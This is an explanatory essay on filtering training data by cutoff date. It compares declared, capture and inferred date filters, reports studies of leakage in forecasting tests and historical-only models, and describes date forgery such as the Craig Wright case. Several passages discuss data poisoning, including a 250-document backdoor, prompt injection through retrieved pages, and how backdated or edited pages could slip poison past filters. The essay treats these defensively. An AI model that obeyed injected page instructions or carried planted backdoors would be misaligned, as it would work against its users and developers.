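Suppose the cutoff is 31 December 2015 and a developer has four web pages about growing tomatoes.

- The first is an old page captured early. Its owner wrote it in 2010, and a crawler saved it in 2013.
- The second is an old page captured late. Its owner also wrote it in 2010, but no crawler found it until 2019.
- The third is a new page with an old declared date. Its owner wrote it in 2021, but it says 2012, and a crawler saved it in 2021. It mentions no datable events.
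- The fourth is an old page since edited. Its owner wrote it in 2010, and a crawler saved it in 2014. In 2020 the owner added a paragraph about gardening during the Covid lockdowns, and a crawler saved the new version that year. The page still says 2010.

| Document | Filter on declared dates | Filter on capture dates | Filter on inferred dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old page captured early | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
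| Old page captured late | Keeps it | Drops it, wrongly | Keeps it |
| New page with an old declared date | Keeps it, wrongly | Drops it | Keeps it, wrongly |
| Old page since edited, 2014 copy | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Old page since edited, 2020 copy | Keeps it, wrongly | Drops it | Drops it, because of the lockdowns |

The capture-date filter is the only one that lets no late text through. Its one mistake is that it wrongly removes a good page about tomatoes. The filter on inferred dates removes the edited page only because of what the owner happened to add, and would have kept it if the owner had added a tip about pruning instead.

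Accepting pages with either an early capture date or an early declared date would readmit the old page captured late, but also the 2021 page that says 2012. The filter can't tell them apart, because both have an early declared date and a late capture date. Looking up when an archive first recorded each address would not be safe either. The edited page's address has a record from 2014, so the filter would accept the 2020 copy, including its paragraph about lockdown.

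## How much later text gets through when nobody is cheating?

If a gardener adds a paragraph to a 2010 web page, a filter that relies on the page's stated date will let the new text through. Honest mistakes like this set a minimum error rate, and forged pages would add to it. The best measurements come from forecasting tests, in which a model searches the web for old pages, and from models trained only on historical text.

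### Date-limited web searches

To get results quickly, researchers often test a forecasting model on questions whose answers they already know, such as whether another country joined NATO before 2024. The model may search the web, but only for pages from before the question opened. Most of these tests enforce this limit with the search engine's own date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how well the filter works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*.

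The researchers took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with outcomes from 2021 to 2025. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches for each question, and the researchers ran them with the cutoff set to the day the question opened. The searches returned 38,879 pages from Google, about 100 per question, and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which had usable results for 389 of the questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then read each page alongside the question and its correct answer, and scored it from 0 to 4 by how much any information from after the cutoff revealed about the answer. A page scored 0 if it had no later information or only something irrelevant, such as a copyright line with a later year.

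| Score | What the later information does | Questions with at least one page at this score or higher, Google | The same, DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concerns the topic but doesn't help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | Gives a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Gives strong evidence, or settles part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | Reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of the pages contained something from after the cutoff (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo), though some of it was trivial. The shares of questions affected are much higher because one bad page in a hundred is enough for a question to count. If major leaks were scattered at random among Google's pages, only about 1.2% of pages would need to contain one for 71% of questions to be affected. Leaks tend to cluster in particular questions, so the true share of pages is probably higher, but it could still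 be quite small.

To check the model's scores, two people labelled 134 of the documents and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model's scores matched theirs 76.1% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same. Its weighted kappa was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and larger disagreements count more, so most of its errors were probably by a single step. The researchers used these labels while refining the model's instructions, so agreement on new documents might be a little lower.

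They also measured how much the leaks helped a forecaster. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer, and had gpt-oss-120b forecast them. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of "yes" and o is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages scored 3 or 4 for leakage. A researcher who trusted the date filter could easily have concluded that web search makes the model a good forecaster. The effect on an ordinary test would probably be smaller, because these questions had the worst leaks and the model saw the leaky pages without the clean ones.

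### How the late information got in

Some pages had been updated after publication. One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a database of missile launches that was first published in 2017, but whose owners kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article. The article itself contained no later information, but a list of related articles on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

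Other pages had the wrong date. For the NATO question, which also opened in November 2021, one Council on Foreign Relations page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Checking the stated date again would not have caught the error.

El Lahib and colleagues also count information that a page reveals by omission. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a forecaster could infer the answer. This doesn't explain how the page passed a filter set to October 2021, when its web address includes "2025/06".

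Earlier cutoffs let more later information through. On Google, 46% of pages contained information from after the cutoff when it was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025, probably because older pages had had more time to be updated. A developer who chooses an early cutoff to be safe could therefore make this particular problem worse if the filter uses declared dates and the text comes from a recent crawl.

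### From search results to training corpora

The audit tested live pages returned by search engines, so its one-third figure doesn't transfer to a training corpus. The searches concerned subjects that stayed in the news after the cutoff, so their pages were especially likely to have been updated. But a developer who filtered a recent crawl on declared dates would also run into updated pages and wrong dates. Lists of related articles would get in too, unless the extraction software removed them along with the menus. Omissions matter much less in training, since a model is unlikely to learn much from what a single page leaves out.

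Filtering by capture date avoids these problems as long as the developer uses the text saved at the time. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how news affects AI forecasts, drew on 17.4 million articles that Common Crawl's news collection had saved between June 2024 and September 2025. The articles' declared dates ran from 1995 to 2029, so the researchers used the crawl times instead. None of 10,000 retrieved articles broke the cutoff. That check apparently compared crawl times with the cutoff. If so, it shows that the filter ran correctly, but it does not separately test whether the articles contain later information.

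Researchers who need live search can have a model check the results for leaks first. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that combines such a model with a date filter and blocks the websites that publish the outcomes. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, used a similar date filter and leak detector, and found that 1.37% of the remaining results still leaked. Each forecast could use up to four searches with five results each. If leaks were independent, a forecast that used all 20 results would have about a 24% chance of including at least one leak, though not necessarily one that gave away the answer.

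### A 1930 model that knew about Roosevelt

These safeguards control what a model can look up, but it may have learned the answer in training. Telling it to ignore what it learned is unreliable, as *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found with several models of the time. The alternative is to train a new model only on old text.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text meant to date from before 1931. When a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie's answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws, with a few of the years wrong. Roosevelt was first elected president in 1932. The announcement is inconsistent about whether this answer came from the 13-billion-parameter model or an earlier version with 7 billion. The larger model had also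 learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Levine and colleagues note that later text can get through when a library catalogue gives a modern document an old date, or when an old document contains something added later, such as an editor's introduction or footnotes.

They had tried to remove such text with a classifier that used n-grams, which are short sequences of words, to look for anachronisms. It judged each document as a whole, and that may be part of the problem. If a 300-page novel from 1880 has a five-page introduction from 1950, more than 98% of the text is old, and the classifier has to keep the introduction or throw away the novel. Scoring passages separately would help, but a short passage gives a classifier less evidence, and a modern introduction may mention nothing modern. The team is working on more advanced classifiers.

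### The model trained on text up to 1913

Luo and colleagues used stricter cleaning rules for the 1700–1913 corpus on which they trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model. Besides library stamps and web addresses, the rules removed title-page lines with prices or publishers' addresses, and the names of editors and shorthand writers in court records. These pieces of text are short and have fairly predictable wording, so rules can remove them much more easily than an introduction.

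To look for remaining leaks, the researchers collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year, and those that a modern model could not identify and date, which left 1,744. They gave each description to a historical model and asked it to identify and date the event. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and a correct detail that was not in the description. The relaxed standard required only the detail. The table shows the share of correct answers.

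| Model | Events before its cutoff, strict | Events before its cutoff, relaxed | Events after its cutoff, strict | Events after its cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before post-training | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after post-training | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, before instruction tuning | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, after tuning on the larger of two sets | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

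A low leakage score is weak evidence that a corpus is clean. TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168, and talkie's 0.9% is nine out of 1,025, but the models also failed most of the questions about events before their cutoffs, many of which must have appeared in their training text. TypewriterLM could date only 6% of those earlier events, so it would probably fail to date most leaked ones too. The strict test found no leaks in talkie, although its makers already knew that its training text covered later events. In an earlier run of the test, talkie had correctly dated the New Deal to 1933.

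Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to likely sources. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and the corpus contained a passage about this from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

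The filter used the catalogue date, which is the year of printing for a single book but can be the year the series began for a volume in a series. A volume from after 1964 could therefore pass a 1913 cutoff. The catalogue was correct, but the filter applied the series' start date to every volume. A developer could fix this by dating each volume separately. Dropping every series would be simpler but would also discard a lot of old text.

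### Searching the corpus itself

Searching a corpus directly can find late text that never appears in the finished model's output. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, gathered 298,102 Polish documents, mostly periodical issues, that catalogues had dated to 1800–1918, and searched them for modern words, copyright notices and phrases that give a later year. The name "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents.

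Such searches need a lot of manual checking. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, so Kocur took it off the list. A genuine document from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan would not be paid off until then, and scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in an old encyclopedia. Kocur excluded about 3,300 documents, or 1.1% of the collection, not counting duplicates and empty files. Some of these were probably false alarms, since digital libraries put their own web addresses on scans of old pages.

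A modern book can also avoid modern vocabulary, so Kocur looked up the archive's records for 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from the archive's lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. Checking the date field had caught none of them.

After training, Kocur found that the filter had also let through modern translations of old books. A small part of the corpus came from a library of literary classics, and the filter had relied on the library's classification by period, which describes the original work and not the translation. At least 90 documents were certainly too late, including 11 volumes of Proust translated in the late 1930s. Together, these documents made up 0.04% of the corpus. Counting every doubtful document from that library would raise the figure to 0.38%.

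Even 0.04% of this corpus is about 2.7 million tokens. The 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000. A few Proust translations are harmless, but a filter with an error rate this low by volume could still let through enough poisoned text for such an attack.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, had a harder task because the open collections of classical Chinese books have no publication dates. For the first version of the corpus, which was meant to end at 1840, Liu dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty (502 to 557). At least 22 files in the training data probably consisted entirely of text from after 1840.

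Liu then had a language model date most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs that contained late names or modern editing marks. The deleted terms almost disappeared from the corpus, as when Kocur's count for "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero, but this shows only that the rules ran. When Liu searched for terms the rules had not used, he found at least four late books, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic. None of Liu's tests on the finished model had revealed this material.

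Editors' additions can be common. Liu cites another project, which trained a small model on Chinese texts from before 1424. Its author later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of the documents.

### Modern text that enters after dating

A correctly dated book with no later additions can still acquire modern text during transcription. Historical corpora depend on optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into text. Older OCR systems often produce misspellings and stray symbols, which slow a model's learning. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, are more accurate because they also use their knowledge of language to work out unclear words.

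*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) explains that this can become a weakness on a faded or damaged page, where the model may rely on what text usually looks like. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) describes such models modernising old spelling and inventing text where the page is hard to read. Levine and colleagues found that such models tended to insert modern facts into the talkie corpus. The catalogue date and the scanned page are then genuine, but some of the words were introduced during transcription. No check of the book's date can detect this, so somebody has to compare the text with the image. The talkie team is building its own OCR system for historical documents.

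The example conversations used in post-training can also bring in modern influence. Kelly and colleagues used existing modern instruction data for their yearly models and removed examples that referred to events after the cutoff. This takes out later facts but leaves modern phrasing and assumptions.

Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made instruction data and made their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the answers Claude preferred. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, the smaller version of talkie was "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists common on modern websites.

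Luo and colleagues were stricter about the answers. Their sources were pre-1913 passages, and the answers had to pass the same kind of vocabulary check as DatedGPT's. Claude wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them. The researchers then trained their own 1913 model on these pairs and had it write questions for 287,860 more answers. A modern model still helped choose which pairs to keep, so some modern influence remained.

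Little evidence suggests that post-training adds many later facts. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested instruction-tuned models with different cutoff years. The models correctly identified 67 of 83 US presidents within their training periods, but no later president or major event. In Luo and colleagues' test, talkie's relaxed leakage score tripled during post-training, but its score on events before the cutoff rose sixfold. Post-training probably made talkie better at expressing what it had already learned, including whatever had leaked into its corpus.

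Modern attitudes are harder to test for than facts. Luo and colleagues point out that their model may have picked up social values from after 1913, which a list of dated events would not reveal.

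## What does training only on older text cost?

An early cutoff leaves a developer with less text and a model that has no information about later events. If the text comes from printed pages, it also contains transcription errors. These problems are easy to confuse because a model trained on old books has all of them, but they need different remedies. A developer who is short of text can train on it several times, but repetition won't add information about smartphones or correct a badly scanned page.

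### How much text is left

Levine and colleagues trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text and think they could collect well over a trillion. They included text only up to the end of 1930 because US copyright had expired on works up to then, so a slightly later cutoff would add little that a developer could freely use.

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) divides Common Crawl's English pages into 114 monthly sets, from May 2013 to July 2024. After basic filtering, the sets held 29 trillion tokens, with 100 to 500 billion in each. A cutoff at the end of 2013 leaves only two sets, one from May and one from late that year, which together hold between 200 billion and 1 trillion tokens. Common Crawl also made three crawls between 2008 and 2012, but Hugging Face notes that they are in an older format and left them out of FineWeb.

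A cutoff at the end of 2022 excludes at most 19 of the 114 sets, because only 19 months remain after it. That leaves about 24 trillion tokens if the excluded sets are of average size, and over 19 trillion even if each is as large as the largest set. The table compares these estimates with the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3, one of the largest training runs documented by 2025.

| Cutoff (end of year) | Text available, in tokens | Share of a 36-trillion-token run |
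|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 0.26 trillion collected, over 1 trillion thought possible | 0.7% to about 3% |
| 2013 | 0.2 to 1 trillion from the web | 0.6% to 3% |
| 2022 | 19 to 24 trillion from the web | 54% to 67% |

The web figures overstate how much text is available because Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month, so a page that Common Crawl saved in ten different months counts ten times. But the figures leave out other languages, and a developer with a 2013 cutoff could also add the old books.

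Avoiding AI text therefore means discarding a fairly small share of this collection, between a sixth and a third with a 2022 cutoff, though that share grows with every new crawl. A cutoff at the end of 2019, before many people had a reason to plant text for language models, would discard roughly half. A 2013 cutoff would discard more than 96%.

Whether a trillion tokens is enough depends on the size of the model. At the efficient ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which talkie also uses, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters. Commercial developers often use well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

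### Training on the same text again

Each full pass through a corpus is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much extra epochs help. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss, the average −log p on text it had not seen, was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. From all the runs they fitted a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that a repeated corpus is worth:

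D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant, which they estimated at about 15. In the formula, repeated text is worth almost as much as new text when R is small. As R grows, D′ levels off at 16U. Four epochs over a trillion tokens would be worth about 3.7 trillion fresh ones, and no number of epochs would be worth more than 16 trillion.

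More recent measurements are less favourable. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained once on fresh text. In a second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The models had at most 361 million parameters. If this holds for much larger models, five epochs over a trillion tokens are worth about 3 trillion fresh tokens (1 + 4 × ½), and ten epochs at the higher ratio are worth about 5.5 trillion.

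Too much repetition can also make a model worse. Chai and Xiong could compare some of their repeated runs with a single epoch over the same text, and about a quarter of those runs ended with a higher loss. The older formula can't represent this, because it never gives repeated text a negative value. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss, relative to training on the same quantity of fresh text, depends on R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters. With a fixed corpus, a larger model therefore tolerates fewer epochs. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. This is a problem for anyone training on old text, because the supply can't grow along with the models.

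Developers can get more from a fixed corpus by changing how they train. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used strong weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small to discourage memorisation. They also trained the model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) combined repetition and similar safeguards against memorisation with ensembles, in which several models make a joint prediction. Their best recipe needed 5.17 times less text than their baseline.

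Kim and colleagues measured this with 200 million tokens, less than a thousandth of talkie's corpus. They predict that the advantage will persist with more text, but it is too early to assume that a trillion old tokens can train a model as well as five trillion would. These methods also use more computation, which a developer may lack.

Repetition also has a security drawback. If a filter misses a poisoned page, training for five epochs shows it to the model five times. An attacker might then succeed with fewer pages, though none of these experiments tested this.

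### Talkie and its modern twin

To measure what talkie lacks, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb's modern web text. The comparison measures the combined effect of missing later knowledge, worse transcription and a different mix of subjects. It does not measure the effect of having less text, because two models of the same size trained with equal computation use roughly the same number of tokens.

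Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but clearly worse on tests of knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions would have made no sense to anyone in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. This figure is approximate because Levine and colleagues published the scores as curves over the course of training, not as single numbers. They suspect that poor transcription and the mix of subjects explain some of the remaining gap. If so, an early cutoff reduces general ability less than the raw scores suggest.

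They also measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*, again based on −log p but this time per byte of text. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

In a harder test, Levine and colleagues checked whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. They put a few example Python functions in the prompt, then set problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test. A model passed a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct. Models trained on old text did far worse than models trained on web text, which includes a lot of code, but the old-text models improved slowly with size.

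All of their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most impressive one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model given 100 attempts could also make a one-character change by luck.

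### What bad transcription costs

All of talkie's training text started on paper. One scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* turned "lovely emerald green" into broken words and stray symbols. To measure the effect of such errors, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and averaged the results of 63 tests. With the same amount of computation, models trained on raw output from conventional OCR learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the output with search-and-replace rules raised this to about 70%.

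If this efficiency carries over to quantities of text, a trillion tokens of cleaned scans are worth about 700 billion tokens of accurate text. This conversion is rough, because a model may recover from some errors with more training. Still, a developer who attributed all the poor results of a model trained on raw scans to its early cutoff would overestimate how much the cutoff reduces performance.

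Unlike missing knowledge, transcription errors can be reduced without moving the cutoff. However, the more accurate transcription systems can add modern facts to the text. Cutoffs of 2013 and 2022 mostly avoid this problem because people typed most web text, so it doesn't need transcribing.

### The same amount of text from different years

DatedGPT gives a better test of the effect of age, because every model in the series was trained on about 100 billion tokens. Yan and colleagues found that the average score on seven general tests rose from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 40.1 for 2017 and 41.8 for 2024. A second set of scores in their appendix averages 40.1 for 2013 and 42.7 for 2024, so the 2013 model scored about two and a half points lower in both sets. A real 2013 corpus would also be smaller than a 2024 one, and these scores don't include the loss from training on less text.

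The largest difference, from 47.4 to 53.6, was on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage. This rarely requires recent facts, so the difference may instead arise because newer crawls contain better pages, or copies of the questions, which date from 2019. All the models scored close to guessing on MMLU, the broadest test of academic knowledge, so the series is too weak to show how much of that knowledge is lost with an early cutoff.

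Tests tied to particular years show the effect of age more directly. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to study how developers choose training text. Four differed only in their cutoff dates, which were 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each of these four on examples from a particular year and tested it on every available year, using five tasks based on news, tweets and scientific papers.

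Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, with the largest losses on news. Fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test did not remove the loss. A gap between the fine-tuning examples and the test lowered scores much more, by about 2.8 points a year. The loss from mismatched pretraining text was steeper when the test was later than the text than when it was earlier. The effect nearly vanished in models with only 20 million parameters, so it may be larger in today's models than in the ones tested.

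In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found the same pattern with three newer web corpora. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on 8.2 billion tokens of each year's text. They then tested each model on text from other years and compared its loss with that of the model trained on the year being tested. The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the years, and it was larger for old models tested on new text than for new models tested on old text.

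Some of this change came from Common Crawl, which widened its coverage in 2017. The number of different sites in FineWeb-Edu doubled that year. AI text can't be the main cause, because the change began long before ChatGPT.

Adding older text doesn't always help. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained models either on all FineWeb text up to a given year or on only the last five years of that text. The models trained on recent text were usually better at predicting the following year's web pages and medical abstracts, but neither approach had a clear advantage on scientific preprints. The researchers recommend sampling old text less often but not discarding it.

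Very early text can still produce a model that is usable by older standards. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series of models, the first trained on text up to December 1999 and the later ones on text extended a year at a time until 2024. Nearly all of them beat BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) on tests of language understanding. But in Yan and colleagues' tests, the 2024 chatbot from this series scored lower than the largest version of GPT-2, averaging 35.6 against 37.6.

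### Training in date order

Developers normally shuffle a corpus, so pages from different years appear in random order. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Common Crawl snapshots in chronological order, from 2018 to 2025. They used 2.5 trillion tokens, about 315 billion from each year, and compared the model with one of the same design trained on 2.5 trillion shuffled tokens from 2020 to 2024.

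The two models scored equally well on general tests by the end of training, although the chronological one was behind for much of it. To test recent knowledge, the researchers wrote questions about 7,167 facts that change over time, such as who coaches a basketball team. The wrong options were mostly answers that had been right in other years. The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020 and scored close to chance on facts from 2024, even though its training text ran up to 2024. Fabre and colleagues suggest that older facts have an advantage because they appear in many crawls.

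Each yearly saved version of the chronological model did best on the year just before its text ended. These versions also forgot some older facts. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the models read text from different ranges of years, but the best year moved steadily from one version to the next, which is good evidence that order matters.

A model with a cutoff loses a little less recent knowledge than the date suggests, because an ordinary model trained on shuffled text would not have learned the last years before its own cutoff very well anyway. A developer with an early cutoff could also recover some knowledge by training on the text in order of capture date. This is risky because the text that comes last has the most influence, and text from the final year is the most likely to be contaminated and has no clean text after it.

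Fabre and colleagues also took the model trained on text up to 2021 and replaced the 2021 text in its last phase of training with text from 2024. Its average score on general tests rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. Newer crawls apparently have some advantage beyond newer facts, even though they contain more AI-generated text.

### Adding a small recent part

This last experiment is close to a compromise that many developers might prefer, in which most of the text is old and a small, carefully checked part is recent. The final phase used about 126 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of the model's training total.

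Li and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then updated it with text from each of the 113 later months. Half of each update was new text and half was replay, meaning text from earlier months. The updated model predicted text from all periods nearly as well as a series of models trained from scratch about every two years, and it took 2.6 times less computation. Without replay, the model lost much of what it had learned from older web text.

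The right mix depended on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics, which changes slowly, but hurt on PyTorch, a programming library that changes often.

Training on newer text can bring only a small improvement on questions about very recent events. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports tests of six existing models after further training on newer crawls. Five of the six improved on questions about events later than any of that text, but the average gain was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

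The recent part also has to be fairly large. Li and colleagues' updates contained about 1.5 billion new tokens a month. At 1,000 tokens a page, that is 18 million pages a year, too many for people to read. "Carefully checked" would therefore have to mean that the text came from trusted sources or passed automatic filters, and both let some poison through.

How much this matters depends on the kind of contamination. If the recent part makes up 5% of the corpus and a quarter of its pages contain AI text, only about 1.25% of the whole corpus is affected, which is probably harmless for a general model. Dilution helps much less against poison. Souly and colleagues created a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, which would make up only 0.002% of a recent part of 18 billion tokens.

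For a forecasting test, the compromise fails completely if the recent part includes the period that the questions ask about.

A developer who includes recent text also has to choose when to train on it. Putting it last should give the model fresher knowledge, but would leave no time for clean training afterwards, which slowly weakened the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment with Pythia.

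### Looking up recent facts

A developer can also train only on old text and let the model search for recent information when a user asks for it. Recent text then doesn't affect the model's parameters, and a bad page affects only the answers that use it. If the developer finds that a site is unreliable, blocking it takes effect at once, whereas removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining.

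Search results can reintroduce the same contamination, as probably happened when chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims. A page can also contain hidden instructions to the model, an attack called prompt injection, which training on older text does not prevent. In forecasting tests, retrieval brings back the leaks that El Lahib and colleagues found in date-limited searches.

Retrieval works best when the missing knowledge is small enough to fit in the prompt. A model with a 2022 cutoff could probably explain a new tax law if given a page about it, because its training text already covered taxes and laws. Talkie could write only very short programs, even with examples of Python in its prompt.

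## How can dates be forged, and which filters does forgery defeat?

An early cutoff deprives a developer of text and knowledge, and it keeps out poison only if the text that passes is as old as it seems. Researchers have found later text in historical corpora, but it got in by accident, for example because a catalogue gave the year a series began instead of the year the text was published. Someone who knows about the cutoff can create the same errors on purpose.

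The simplest way to forge a date is to backdate a document, giving it a declared date earlier than its real one. A forger can also keep an old date and change the text it is attached to, or tamper with an archive's copies.

### New text with an old date

A filter on declared dates relies on publishers to state them honestly. Publishers write the byline, the metadata and the web address themselves, so a false date takes no more effort than a true one. The misdated page about NATO that El Lahib and colleagues found got through a search engine's date filter by accident, and a deliberate forgery would get through in the same way.

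The dates attached to computer files can also be forged. A computer dates a new file by its own clock, which the user can change. Git, the software most programmers use to keep a history of their code, stores a date with every change, but that date comes from the contributor's computer.

Git makes it hard to insert a change undetected into the middle of an existing history. It computes each change's hash from the content, the date and the previous change's hash, so an insertion alters every later hash, and anyone with an older copy can see the difference. A new project has no older copies to compare against, so its entire history can consist of false dates. The hosting site's record of when the project arrived is better evidence, because the contributor doesn't write it.

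### Craig Wright's documents

One of the best-documented cases of backdating concerns the origin of Bitcoin. Its design first appeared in October 2008, in a paper by somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, later claimed to be Satoshi, and to support the claim he needed documents from before the paper came out.

In December 2015 *Wired* and Gizmodo published evidence for the claim, some of it from old posts on Wright's blog. SiliconANGLE reported that *Wired* had noted signs of editing in the posts, and within days Fortune (2015) described them as "amended ex post facto".

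The evidence also included a public encryption key that seemed to be Satoshi's. Motherboard's *Satoshi's PGP Keys Are Probably Backdated and Point to a Hoax* reports that one of its reporters made a key that appeared to date from 2008 in about ten minutes. A colleague made one for Satoshi's email address that appeared to date from 2004. A key can prove that its holder wrote a message, but the date inside it is only declared. According to the logs of Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, the supposed Satoshi key was not on the public key servers in 2011. Its owner could have kept it private until later, so the logs don't prove that the key was new, but they left its stated date without independent support.

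The dispute reached the High Court in London, where an industry group, the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), asked for a declaration that Wright was not Satoshi. The judge granted it after a six-week trial and found forgery "on a grand scale", according to a summary by a lawyer at the firm that represented COPA (Wortley, 2024, *COPA v Wright*). The judgment (Mellor, 2024, *COPA v Wright*) lists more than 20 forgeries connected with the drafting of the Bitcoin paper, including handwritten minutes of a meeting and a coffee-stained printout.

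The High Court's appendix, *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024), explains how experts exposed the forgeries. The most elaborate was a copy of a hard drive that Wright presented as a "time capsule" from 31 October 2007. It began as a genuine copy of a computer last used in July 2007. Over three days in September 2023, Wright added, changed and deleted files on it, using a computer with its clock set back to October 2007.

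Wright overlooked several other records. More than 165,000 files carried an identifier from the original computer, but 71 of the documents he relied on carried a different one. The drive also contained logs of a type that its 2007 version of Windows did not keep, and these recorded edits from 17 September 2023. The experts then recovered a deleted earlier version of the drive, in which a document supposedly written before Bitcoin cited a paper from 2016. The version Wright gave the court had a question mark in place of the year. A simpler check exposed some backdated accounting entries, using a log that listed entries in the order they were added.

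Wright also adapted to the experts' methods. COPA's expert served a first report at the beginning of September 2023. All but one of the documents Wright newly relied on after that were in formats, such as plain text, that store little or no information about their own history. Mellor thought Wright had probably chosen one of these formats, LaTeX, because he wrongly believed it would not expose him.

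The experts who caught Wright had the drive, its deleted files and months to study them. A training pipeline discards nearly all the evidence they used, usually keeping only a document's words and perhaps one date. Wright's finished documents would probably have passed a filter on declared dates, and removing the 2016 citation is the kind of edit that gets a forgery past a filter on inferred dates.

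### New text in an old place

In both the edited blog posts and the altered hard drive, the forged material sat among material that really was old. This kind of forgery fools anyone who dates a whole page, site or collection and assumes everything in it is equally old. An attacker can do the same by commenting under an old article or buying an expired domain.

A capture-date filter can deal with an edited page, provided that the developer trains on the same copy whose date the filter checked.

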